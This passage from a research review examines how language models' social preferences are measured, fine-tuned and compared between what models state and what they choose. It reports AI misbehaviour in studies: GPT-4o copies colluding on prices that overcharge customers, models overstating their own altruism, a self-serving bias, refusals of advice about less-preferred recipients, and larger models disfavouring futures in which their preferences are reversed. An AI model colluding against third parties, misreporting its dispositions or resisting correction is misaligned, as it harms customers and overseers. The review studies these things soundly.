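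Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers wrote down a utility function, computed what an agent with that function would choose under various payoffs, and trained GPT-4o on a few hundred of these choices, each with a written explanation. One version was trained to maximise only its own payoff, and the other to put weight on the Kantian term as well. When the researchers fitted the utility function again, the estimates had moved towards the values used to generate the examples. Both versions also made choices that were more sensible given their expectations of the other player, which the original model often failed to do.

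The training had effects outside the games. The Kantian version's score for resisting prompts designed to get around its safety training rose from 0.22 to 0.84, and its accuracy on one part of a test for social bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97. It made up facts as often as before. The training examples also included written moral reasoning, so the new utility function may not explain the gains. Training another copy on similar explanations attached to different choices would help separate the effects of the reasoning from those of the utility function.

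In a pricing simulation, two copies of a model repeatedly set prices in the same market, with an instruction not to undermine profits. The original GPT-4o cooperated with its rival and drifted to the monopoly price, sometimes above it. The selfish version settled at the monopoly price, while the Kantian version resisted stable collusion and moved towards competitive prices when encouraged to explore. In this market, being considerate to the other player means overcharging customers, who are not players. A high welfare weight estimated in two-player games therefore does not protect third parties, and a model with such a weight may even harm them.

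Buchanan and Foster controlled a simpler preference more precisely. They trained Llama 3.1 8B so that the gap between the scores of its two answers matched the gap implied by a chosen level of risk aversion. The target levels were 0.0001 and 0.0045, and the trained models' estimated levels on new menus were 0.000087 and 0.004560. Buchanan and Foster say both targets fall within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but each estimate is more than three of their reported standard errors from its target. These differences are far too small to matter in practice.

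Training also made the model more stable. Its probabilities for identical investments became almost equal, and a useless third option had little effect on the nearly risk-neutral version (see the table above). The more risk-averse version improved less, and its independence score fell from 0.920 to 0.800, although the shift was worth only about half a point of return. Instability under irrelevant changes is therefore avoidable in language models. This model may have been unstable largely because nobody had trained it to answer such questions consistently.

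Fine-tuning can also change a model's whole preference ranking. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, another language model played six Americans whose profiles were drawn from census data. Agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The experiment shows that such training works, though the target was one model's simulation of what citizens want.

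### No preference, or a default that gives way

There are two ways to interpret this malleability. One is that a model that becomes selfish when told to, and Kantian after a few hundred training examples, never had a preference of its own. It only had a disposition to play whatever part the context suggests, including the generous assistant. The other is that the model has a stable default that instructions and training can override. People who follow an employer's policy at work still have their own opinions, and people whose values change after years in a new country still had values before they moved.

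The results for simulated politicians support the first interpretation, since the model ranks outcomes as readily for them as for itself. The dictator game supports the second, because "generous" barely changed what Llama gave and "selfish" changed it a lot. Defenders of the first interpretation can reply that "assistant" is also a role, and that post-training has made it the usual one. This seems right, but accepting it means accepting most of the second interpretation, because a role that a model plays whenever nobody assigns another is a default, wherever it came from.

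The comparison with people is weaker for training. A person can notice an attempt to change their values and resist it. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences, especially strong ones, had been reversed, but they say this does not show that models actively resist such changes. A model can state a dislike of being changed and still be easy to change. In the fine-tuning experiments, a few hundred to about ten thousand examples were enough to change preferences, and none of the reports mentions a preference that fine-tuning failed to change.

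Calling the default the model's *own* preference should imply more than that the model shows it when the prompt doesn't specify one. One sign that the default is more than a starting point would be that it takes many more examples to make the model more selfish than to make it more generous by the same amount. Another would be that the model tends to return to the default after further training on unrelated material. Researchers could run both tests on open models with little compute, but the fine-tuning experiments described here included neither.

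For now, the second interpretation describes a particular version of a model under a particular prompt reasonably well. It is more reliable for the direction of a preference than for its size. Llama clearly favours even splits across several wordings of the persona prompts, but an exchange rate such as 10 American lives for one Japanese life depends on forcing the model to answer, fitting a slope to its answers, and giving it no chance to think first. A buyer who relies on a measured welfare weight would need to measure it again after every update, in the role the system will have.

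## How stated and revealed preferences differ

Fitting a welfare weight takes many choices, whereas asking the model what it cares about takes one question. Several teams have checked whether models' answers match their choices, and they usually find a gap. However, they use that word for three different comparisons:

- *Self-description against choice.* A model says that it is altruistic, and its choices turn out to be less altruistic, or more so.
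- *Principle against case.* A model endorses a general rule, such as paying people for what they contribute, and then decides a particular case in a way that seems to break the rule.
- *Announced weights against implied weights.* A model says that one outcome matters ten times as much as another, and its decisions imply a different ratio.

Comparing a model's stated weights with the weights inferred from its choices is the most informative, because both are numbers in the same unit. If a model instead rates its generosity at 6 out of 7 and gives away 40 percent of a sum, there is no way to tell whether it is exaggerating, because a 6 does not correspond to any set percentage.

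Most of these studies also use the term "revealed preference" loosely. The choices are usually answers about imaginary people and money, so by Wang and colleagues' standard, most of these studies compare two kinds of stated preference. The gap between the two is still worth measuring because it shows how much a model's answer depends on how the question is asked, but it doesn't show that the model acts differently from what it says.

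### Claims of altruism

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared three measures of altruism in 24 models from nine providers, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

One measure adapts the implicit association test, which infers people's attitudes from how quickly they sort words into categories. Language models have no meaningful reaction times, so Andric asked them to sort 32 words under "self-interest" or "other-interest". The score runs from −1 to 1 and rises when positive words go under other-interest and negative words under self-interest. The models averaged 0.87. But the words included "selfless", "altruistic", "selfish" and "self-serving", so a model can score well just by knowing English. Andric acknowledges that the test measures associations between meanings rather than unconscious attitudes.

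Another measure consists of 17 scenarios with two options each, one better for oneself and one better for others. In one, a friend has 100 dollars and can either keep or donate all of it. In others, the choice is between relaxing on a free Saturday and helping a neighbor move, or between waiting for help and swimming out to a drowning stranger. Each model answered every scenario three times. Finally, the models rated 15 statements about their own altruism from 1 to 7, and Andric converted the ratings to a percentage.

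The models scored 77.5 percent on the questionnaire and chose the altruistic option 65.6 percent of the time. For 18 of the 24 models, the questionnaire score was more than 5 points above the share of altruistic choices. The gap was largest for Grok 4 Fast, at 33 points. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a questionnaire score 17 points below its share of altruistic choices. Andric calls the overall pattern a "virtue signaling gap".

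The behavioral measure barely measures behavior, because the prompt told the model that it was advising a friend. Even within the story, someone else would bear the loss from a generous choice. Andric concedes that the scenarios measure the altruism that models recommend to others. This framing can matter a great deal, since some models, such as Llama 4 Scout, are far less generous as advisers than as players. The forced choice is also artificial, because in a pilot with a third, balanced option, every model picked it every time. The final version therefore made models choose between two extremes that the pilot models had always avoided.

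The size of the gap is largely arbitrary too. An average rating of 5.65 out of 7 is not a prediction that the model will choose altruistically 77.5 percent of the time. The 11.9-point gap also amounts to only about two of the 17 scenarios, so replacing two that models nearly always answer selfishly with two that they nearly always answer generously would close it. The drowning-stranger scenario might be one to replace, since rescue advice usually warns untrained people against swimming out.

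Comparing models with each other avoids the problem of mismatched scales, because it tests only whether models that claim more altruism also choose it more often. The correlation was 0.36, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66, so the data fit anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. For future tests, Andric recommends asking models to predict their own choices. This would be a much better comparison because the predictions and choices would be in the same unit.

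### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions and several concrete scenarios for each. They put ten paraphrases of every general question to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and measured how much the share of answers favoring a principle changed in the scenarios. The average change was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini. On questions about equality and fairness the changes were smaller, at 20 and 25 points. Gu and colleagues left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84 percent of the general questions. It did take sides in the concrete scenarios, but its neutral answers gave no stated principle to compare those choices with.

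Some of the changes aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 said that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and that a self-driving car should swerve into one pedestrian to avoid hitting five, but should not swerve into two. Gu and colleagues count this as abandoning a utilitarian principle, but the model had agreed only to trade one life for five. All its answers fit a rule under which hitting someone by swerving counts *k* times as much as hitting someone by going straight, with *k* between 2.5 and 5. The general answer was consistent with a wide range of weights, and the specific cases narrowed that range.

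In other pairs, the general question and the scenario are about different things. One general question is whether *people* put looks above money when choosing a partner, which is a factual question about people, not about the model's preferences. In another pair, GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. It then read about a colleague who contributes 5 percent less than others but insists on an equal bonus, and when it had to pick his motive, it picked greed. When the prompt made "you" the one who contributes less, it picked the nobler motive, that performance is hard to measure. The model never decided what anyone should be paid, so it did not break the principle it had endorsed. The difference between its two answers does look like a self-serving bias, which would matter in a system that weighs its own interests against other people's.

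Gu and colleagues also compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. GPT-4.1 has a higher average than Gemini (0.70 compared with 0.42), and they interpret this as a deeper change in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. The divergence can't show that, because it is calculated from the same answer frequencies as the simple difference and only gives more weight to departures from near-certainty. A change from 50 to 90 percent gives a divergence of 0.37, and a change from 95 to 55 percent gives 0.69, although both are changes of 40 points.

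The gap also depends on which answers the prompt allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They got each model's stated ranking by asking which of two values it prefers, and its revealed ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas where values conflict. They correlated the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In some versions of the prompt, the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

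| Neutral answers allowed when comparing values | Neutral answers allowed in the dilemmas | Correlation of the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Yes | No | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Yes | Yes | Near zero or negative for many models |

Llama's correlation rose between the first row and the second because the neutral answers removed comparisons on which the model had no firm view. The model did not become more faithful to its values, since only the way of asking about them changed. When neutral answers were also available in the dilemmas, many models gave them so often that too few decisions remained for a stable ranking. The low correlations in the last row are therefore weak evidence of hypocrisy. A study that reports only one of these versions could describe the same model as fairly consistent or badly inconsistent,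 depending on the version.

### Stated costs and implied costs

Yamin and colleagues compare weights directly, using medical diagnosis. A diagnosis can go wrong by missing an illness or by raising a false alarm. Let *R* be the cost of a missed illness relative to a false alarm, and let *p* be the probability that the patient is ill. Counting a false alarm as 1, declaring the patient healthy costs *p* × *R* on average, and declaring the patient ill costs 1 − *p*. Declaring the patient ill is therefore better when

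*p* × *R* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *R*)

A model that states a ratio of 10 should diagnose illness whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. If it does so only above 30 percent, its decisions imply an *R* of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Someone who relied on the stated ratio would expect the model to diagnose illness in a patient with a 20 percent chance of it, but the model would declare that patient healthy.

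This calculation requires the probability the AI assigns to the patient being ill. Yamin and colleagues asked for that probability in one conversation and for the decision in another, where the AI could also defer. They then fitted a logit choice model to the decisions to estimate how heavily the AI weighed a missed illness and a deferral relative to a false alarm. In separate prompts, they asked for these weights directly, both for the condition in general and for particular patients. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and colic.

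The option to defer changes the thresholds. Suppose *R* is 10 and deferring is half as bad as a false alarm. The best policy is then to declare the patient healthy below 5 percent, defer between 5 and 50 percent, and declare the patient ill above 50 percent. An observer who looked only at the diagnoses of illness might conclude that the model weighs both errors equally. To recover *R*, the observer also needs the lower threshold, because *R* = (1 − upper threshold) / lower threshold = 0.5/0.05 = 10.

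The stated ratios tended to be higher than the implied ones. To test how well each set of costs describes the decisions, Yamin and colleagues worked out the best decision under those costs, given the model's own probabilities, and counted how often the model made it.

| Model | Costs stated in general (%) | Costs stated for each patient (%) | Costs fitted to decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24 | 28 | 82 |
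| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58 | 58 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 32 | 73 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55 | 60 | 61 |

The fitted costs have an advantage, since they come from the same decisions that they are then scored on. With so few parameters, this can't explain a difference of more than 50 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but it might explain Llama's much smaller one. On heart disease, the costs that Llama stated for each patient actually matched more of its decisions than the fitted costs did, 68 percent compared with about 50. (This can happen because the fitting maximizes the likelihood of the decisions and not the number of matches.)

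A high score for the fitted costs doesn't show that a model weighed anything carefully. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and a deferral cost near zero perfectly fits the choices of a model that always defers. That may be why GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs 99 percent of the time on diabetes and its stated costs 0 percent of the time.

The wording of the prompts is a bigger problem. The question about costs asks what they "should be", which invites the model to recommend a rule rather than report the one it follows. The question about the diagnosis asks whether the patient is "likely" to have the condition. A truthful model that never defers will answer yes whenever it puts the probability above 50 percent, however bad it thinks a missed illness is, so its revealed *R* will be 1. Some of the gap could therefore come from a model giving sensible answers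 to two different questions. A fairer test would tell the model that its decision determines whether the patient gets treatment, and ask which ratio it will apply.

Even when the prompt specified the costs to use, the models did not reliably apply them. The ratios implied by their choices usually moved towards the specified ones, but often fell short or overshot. For GPT-5, they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning.

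None of this measures how a model weighs its own objectives against others' welfare, because it has no stake in the diagnosis. A missed illness and a false alarm both fall on other people, so *R* compares one harm to others with another. To measure a welfare weight, the method would need an outcome that counts as a gain to the model. Suppose the model earns *g* points for settling a case itself instead of deferring, deferring does the patient no harm, and a wrong diagnosis costs the patient *H* points. If the model puts its chance of error at *q* and has a welfare weight of *w*, it should settle the case when

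*g* > *w* × *q* × *H*

With *H* at 100 and *q* at 0.2, a model that starts settling cases once *g* passes 10 has a weight of 10/20, or 0.5. The researcher could then ask the model what weight it applies and compare its answer with this number. The researcher has to use the model's own estimate of how often it errs for *q*, because the same switching point implies a weight of 1 if the model thinks it errs only 10 percent of the time. The points would also have to pass the two checks for an own payoff.

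### Paying to reach a favorite topic

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave three Claude models choices with a small but real consequence. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, using three wordings of the question 100 times each. When asked what they would *most* like to discuss, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mentioned consciousness and understanding most, while Sonnet 3.7 leaned towards AI and creativity.

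Each model then explored a text environment with four rooms of 20 letters each. One room had letters on the topics the model had named. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The model replied to every letter it read, so its choice of room determined what it worked on next.

In some sessions, Tagliabue and Dung introduced coins after the model had read four letters. In the cost condition, the model received 200 coins and had to pay 20 to enter its favorite room, 10 to enter the coding or repetitive-task room, and 2 to enter the criticism room. In the reward condition, it earned 2 coins for entering its favorite room and 20 for entering the criticism room. They ran ten sessions per model and condition. The table shows the average percentage of letters that the model read in its favorite room, where reading at random would give 25%.

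| Model | No coins | Favorite room costs most | Favorite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42 | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 28 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26 | 27 | 19 |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favored the topics they had named, and Sonnet 3.7 did not. When reading criticism earned the most coins, Opus 4 still read slightly more letters in its favorite room than in the criticism room (3.6 versus 3.3 per session). The two Sonnet models switched to criticism, which made up nearly half of what they read.

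Tagliabue and Dung suggest that continued visits to the expensive room indicate a strong preference, because it cost ten times as much to enter as the cheapest one. But the price was low in practice. A single payment of 20 coins gave access to all 20 letters, and Sonnet 4 finished with 130 of its 200 coins on average. The coins also bought nothing except entry, and Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save them, so spending them was not a sacrifice.

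The percentages also include the first four letters, which the model read before the coins appeared. Sessions often lasted only about ten letters, so the table probably understates how much the coins changed behavior. In the reward condition, Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the criticism room and collected 1,150 coins on average. This could mean that it wanted coins, or that it took the announcement of a reward as an instruction to maximize it. The test would be much better if it charged the model for each letter and let the coins buy something the model also chooses elsewhere.

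### Where the gaps come from

One likely cause of the gap between stated and revealed preferences is that developers train models in how to talk about themselves as well as in how to act, and the two kinds of training need not agree. Tagliabue and Dung point out that if training rewards a model for denying that it has feelings, the denial is no evidence that it has none, and that if a model is trained to say it is suffering, the claim is no evidence that it is. The same reasoning should apply to a model trained to say that it puts others first. Andric suggests that training may reward models for expressing prosocial values without rewarding them for acting on those values, but did not test this. A researcher could do so by comparing a model before and after post-training. If the model's claims become more altruistic and its choices don't, training on self-description is probably responsible.

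A model may also not know what drives its choices. In one of Gu and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking partner when playing "Peter" and the better-paid one when playing "Kate", although Peter and Kate had the same looks and income. Asked to explain Kate's choice, it talked about compatibility and never mentioned gender, the only relevant difference. Models may still have some self-knowledge. Tagliabue and Dung cite a 2024 finding that models have some information about themselves that they could not have gained by observing other models.

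Measurement error can produce a gap even in a model that knows itself well. If each measure contains random error, the observed correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, that is, how strongly each would correlate with a repetition of itself. With both reliabilities at 0.6, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.36, the figure in Andric's study.

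Error can also shift an average. In a task with two options in random order, a model that answers by position chooses the altruistic option half the time. Suppose a model would choose altruistically in 77.5 percent of scenarios but answers by position in 43 percent of trials. It would score about 66 percent, so an accurate self-report would seem to overstate its altruism by 12 points. A rate of 43 percent is high, but a lower rate would still explain part of the gap.

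Models' self-reports can be just as unreliable. Tagliabue and Dung gave the same three Claude models a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire, scored from 42 to 294, with each item in a new conversation. Repeated runs of the same prompt varied little, with a standard deviation of about 5 for Opus 4 and 4 for Sonnet 4. But asking Opus 4 to put its answer in a code block raised its average score from 178 to 204. Telling Sonnet 4 to assume that it dislikes cats raised its score from 170 to 198, a shift of 11 percent of the scale, which is about as large as the gap between claimed and chosen altruism in Andric's study. The questionnaire doesn't ask about altruism, but there is little reason to expect self-ratings of altruism to be much steadier.

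### Which measure to believe

Economists often trust choices more than statements because people can state a preference without giving anything up. This reasoning applies when choosing requires a sacrifice, but in most of these experiments the model gives up no more by choosing than by stating a preference. A one-letter answer about an imaginary drowning stranger is therefore no better evidence of the model's real preference than a rating from 1 to 7.

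The ratio implied by the model's decisions is usually better for predicting its next diagnosis under the same prompt, but the stated ratio may be better for deciding how a diagnostic system should behave. If missed illnesses really are ten times as bad as false alarms, a model that flags patients only above 30 percent flags too few, and its stated ratio is a better guide to the right policy than its decisions are.

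Mahajan and colleagues tested whether reminding a model of its stated values brings its choices into line with them, as it should if the statements work like commitments. They put each model's own ranking of the 16 values in the system prompt before the dilemmas. A few small models became more consistent with their rankings, but many models, including the Claude models, became less consistent. They note that an earlier study had more success with fewer values, with an improvement of about 23 percent for three values but only 4 percent for six.

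Gu and colleagues observed that when a general question and its scenarios were in the same conversation, the models tended to stay consistent with what they had just said, so their general answer was more like a commitment. The researchers used separate conversations to avoid this effect. A developer could therefore make a model look more faithful to its principles by asking about the principles and the scenarios together, but this would not change how the model behaves for users who never ask about its principles.

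## Whether measured preferences predict behaviour in other settings

A company that lets an AI system negotiate contracts or manage a shared budget wants to know how the system will weigh other parties' interests when it does so. A utility function fitted to the system's choices about dividing 100 imaginary dollars is useful to the company only if it also predicts the system's choices in negotiations or budgeting.

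Suppose a model's answers in dictator games imply a welfare weight *w* of 1, and the model then plays a public goods game with one partner. Each token it contributes leaves it 0.4 tokens worse off, after its own share of the return, and gives the partner 0.8, so contributing is worthwhile if *w* is above 0.5. The fitted weight therefore predicts that the model will contribute everything. If it contributes nothing, the weight describes little beyond how the model answers dictator games.

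To pass, a prediction must use the weight estimated in the original setting, without refitting it to the new choices. It must also be more accurate than rules that involve no preferences. If a model keeps all its tokens in 90 percent of rounds, the rule "always keep everything" is right 90 percent of the time, so a utility function that is right 88 percent of the time adds nothing. The new setting must also be substantially different, because predicting more answers to the same kind of question is a much easier test. Most of the good fits described so far have passed only that easier test.

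### Elicitation tasks against games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, ran probably the most thorough test so far for allocation tasks. They fitted one utility function to three models' answers in 15 elicitation tasks and, separately, to the same models' choices in three games. Apart from a scaling constant, it is

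utility = *M* × [(1 − *h*) × own + *h* × partner's] − *I* × |own − partner's| + *V* × environment

*M* is the weight on money, and *h* is the partner's share of that weight. *I* is the weight on the gap between the payoffs, and it is negative for a chooser that likes inequality. *V* is the weight on an environmental outcome, which the prompt reports separately and which never adds to anyone's earnings. *M*, *V* and the absolute value of *I* add up to 1. When *I* is zero, the welfare weight is *h*/(1 − *h*).

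Players also make mistakes. In a game about a shared fishery, for example, a player may take too much because it doesn't care about its partner, or because it didn't see that the stock would collapse two rounds later. An observer who assumes perfect planning will mistake the oversight for selfishness. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated five error terms together with the preferences:

- *Precision*: how reliably the model picks actions with higher utility.
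- *Discounting*: how much less the later rounds count.
- *Short-sightedness* (*ω*): the probability that the model considers only the current round.
- *Repetition*: a tendency to repeat or avoid its previous action.
- *Lapses* (*ε*): the probability that it picks an action at random.

With 11 possible actions in each round, the probability of an action is

P = (1 − *ε*) × [(1 − *ω*) × P(full planning) + *ω* × P(current round only)] + *ε*/11

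Both probabilities in the brackets depend on precision and repetition, and the full-planning one also depends on discounting. At a lapse rate of 0.11, every action has at least a 1 percent chance of being chosen, so one very unusual choice can't change the fitted preferences much.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating everything together does not solve the identification problem. Their starting assumptions also favour good planning, so where the data don't distinguish an odd preference from a mistake, the estimates lean towards the odd preference.

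The researchers tested three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Of the 15 elicitation tasks, ten were established, including budgets like Andreoni and Miller's and menus like those used to measure the social value orientation angle. The researchers designed the other five. The games lasted one to five rounds, and the model and a scripted partner each received 10 new tokens per round. The prompt stated the partner's rule.

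- In the *public goods game*, contributions cost the contributor something and raise total earnings, as in the example above.
- In the *collective-risk dilemma*, the players risk losing part of what they kept if their joint contribution misses a threshold.
- In the *common-pool dilemma*, both players extract from a shared stock. The return on effort falls as total effort rises, and the stock collapses if they run it down too far.

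For each game, Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios with different stakes, partners and starting positions, and ran 100 of them ten times.

Without a persona prompt, the elicitation tasks and the games gave very different weights. In the elicitation tasks, all three models put about half of the money weight on the partner, which corresponds to a *w* of about 1. In all three games, *h* was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games. The weight on inequality was near zero in both settings, whereas Cook and colleagues had attributed other models' even splits to inequality aversion. With varied prices, these three models look more like total-maximisers, though not in the games.

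Different weights can lead to the same actions, so Abels and colleagues also compared the choices themselves. They used the weights from the elicitation tasks to predict the last round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. Every model in every game earned more for itself than the weights predicted. The difference was particularly large for Muse Glimmer and Qwen in the public goods game, where the weights predicted a fairly balanced outcome but the models left their partners with little.

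Strategy can't explain this result. In the last round, the model knows the partner's rule and can't influence the partner, so the public goods game becomes an allocation task. With the returns in the example, the partner gains 2 tokens for each token the model gives up, the same rate as in the 60-token budget where passed tokens are worth double. The models' apparent regard for the partner fell sharply even though the payoffs made this the same kind of choice.

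### High partner payoffs without concern for the partner

In the other two games the partners did better, even though the fitted weight on them was again close to zero. This can happen because a selfish player sometimes has to protect its partner to protect itself.

In a collective-risk dilemma, the partner might contribute 5 tokens toward a threshold of 10, with a 90 percent chance that both players lose everything they kept if the threshold is missed. A model that contributes nothing keeps 10 tokens but has an expected payoff of only 1. If it contributes 5, it keeps the other 5 for certain. A purely selfish model and a model with a *w* of 1 therefore both contribute 5, which raises the partner's expected payoff from 0.5 to 5.

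In the common-pool dilemma, each extra unit of effort a player puts in lowers the return on all of that player's effort. Suppose each unit earns 1.2 tokens more than it costs, minus 0.1 for every unit that either player puts in, and the partner puts in 4 units. In a single round, a selfish model does best by putting in 4 units rather than the maximum of 10, which leaves the partner 2.4 tokens better off than if the model had put in 10. A model with a *w* of 1 would put in 2 units. A researcher can distinguish the two models by comparing the partner's payoff with what a selfish player would have left, but not just by checking whether the partner did well.

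### Assigned profiles and transfer between games

One of the two methods may be unable to detect concern for others. Abels and colleagues could check this because they also gave the models 24 persona prompts, each describing different priorities. One describes someone who cares about nothing, so it has no target weights. For the other 23, the table compares some of the assigned weights with the average estimates.

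| Weight | Assigned | Estimate from elicitation tasks | Estimate from games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the money weight (*h*) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| | 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Money (*M*) | 1/3 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| | 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| | 1 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Environment (*V*) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| | 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Inequality (*I*) | −1 | −0.97 | −0.99 |
| | −0.5 | −0.34 | −0.27 |
| | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

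Both methods find altruism where the prompt assigns it and almost none where the prompt rules it out, so the gap that appears without a persona reflects a real difference in how the models choose. But the elicitation tasks gave the environment a weight of 0.21 even for profiles that should ignore it. Some of the models' default concern for the environment therefore probably comes from the tasks, many of which are about environmental causes.

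The models followed the broad priorities they were assigned much better than the exact balance. In the games, an assigned money weight of one third was practically indistinguishable from one half. The setting also mattered. The environment-only profile had an estimated weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. A user who asks an agent to weigh the other side's interests equally can expect it to move towards equal weights but not to reach them.

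Abels and colleagues then used the weights and error terms from one game, without refitting, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of a perfect planner that had the assigned weights. The transferred weights and error terms usually predicted the model's action at least as often as the perfect planner did. The exceptions were Qwen when predicting choices in the common-pool dilemma, and Muse Glimmer when predicting from that game to the public goods game. The collective-risk dilemma was the best source for predicting choices in the other two games.

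The transferred model also assigned much higher probabilities to what the models did, but this is less convincing than the accuracy results because the usual scoring heavily penalises confident errors. The penalty for a prediction is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the action that occurred. A perfect planner is nearly certain of its choice, so a different action may have a *p* of 0.001 and a penalty of 6.9, whereas a hedged prediction of 0.3 has a penalty of 1.2.

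These transfer scores average over the 23 profiles, so the same instruction was in the prompt in both games. They are good evidence that a model carries an instruction from one game to the next, and weaker evidence that it carries over preferences of its own, though the near-zero *h* in all three games without a persona suggests that it does. Because the weights and error terms moved together, it's unclear how much of the success comes from preferences rather than habits such as repeating the last action. Both mattered within each game, since fitting them together predicted new scenarios better than either fixing the preferences at their assigned values or assuming perfect planning.

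For Gemma and Qwen, the profiles that looked more altruistic in the elicitation tasks generally also looked more altruistic in the games. The tasks can therefore help compare differently instructed versions of a model, even though they don't correctly predict how it plays without instructions.

### Working for a preferred outcome

In a game, the model still chooses among payoffs. Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman moved further from the original questions in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by testing whether a model does better work when the reward is an outcome it prefers.

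The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a named country. A Thurstonian model fitted to these choices predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. The seven models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese for an imaginary competition. The researchers promised in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

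Three other language models judged the resulting 8,400 pairs of texts without seeing the promised outcome. They judged each pair in both orders, and a majority vote decided the winner. Zhou and Ackerman tested further contrasts in the same way to check that quality could change at all.

| Text written under | Compared with | Win rate, ties excluded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome | A dispreferred outcome | 51.2 |
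| A plea for effort | No plea | 76.8 |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2 |
| A harmful cause | No cause | 40.5 |
| A preferred outcome | The ordinary prompt from the effort test | 48.6 |

The interval around 51.2 percent runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so on average the preferred outcome could add at most a few points, whereas a plea added 27. Larger gaps in fitted utility didn't increase the effect, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

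The models weren't already doing their best for everyone, even though the dispreferred outcomes often involved saving lives. The plea produced better work than an ordinary prompt, while preferred outcomes did not. Indifference to the promised consequences doesn't explain the results either, because a harmful cause made the work worse. Developers had probably trained models to avoid the causes Zhou and Ackerman chose, so a trained aversion affected the writing even though the fitted ranking didn't predict its quality.

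Unlike the reward, though, the plea is an instruction, and it implies that the reader wants something more elaborate. The essays written after a plea were about 17 words longer and used more rare words. With a reward, the model has to infer that winning matters, that more effort would help it win, and that the sponsor would really pay. If it doubts that the sponsor would pay, it has little reason to try harder, whatever its preferences.

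Post-training may also reward models for working equally hard for everyone, as a good doctor does even when they like some patients more than others. The null result therefore shows only that these rankings didn't act as incentives for writing quality, and they may still affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman say they left out the latest frontier models because of the cost.

Writing quality is also an odd measure of the preferences that cause the most concern. According to a forum post about the experiment, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from Western Europe. A bias like that would matter most when a model helps decide who gets something.

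### Advice, refusals and random picks

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether models' preferences predict their donation advice and allocations. They asked five unnamed frontier models to compare 72 possible donation recipients, and used the answers to rank the recipients for each model. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked each model which of two recipients to donate to. The ranking from this advice correlated with the model's own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

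The advice question nearly paraphrases the preference question, and the prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own taste. But the request is realistic, and a user who makes it gets the model's ranking without asking for it. In a revised version, Slama and colleagues gave the simulated users their own priorities, some of which conflicted with the model's, and still found that the advice followed the model's preferences.

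The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they preferred less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). These refusals are harder to explain as the models merely restating their measured preferences, because nobody asked them to express a preference by refusing.

Slama and colleagues tested whether models do better work for recipients they prefer. They told the models that correct answers to yes-or-no reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. For the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy ranged from 88.9 to 89.5 percent. On longer tasks that required tools, no model did reliably better for recipients it preferred, although there were too few trials to detect a small effect.

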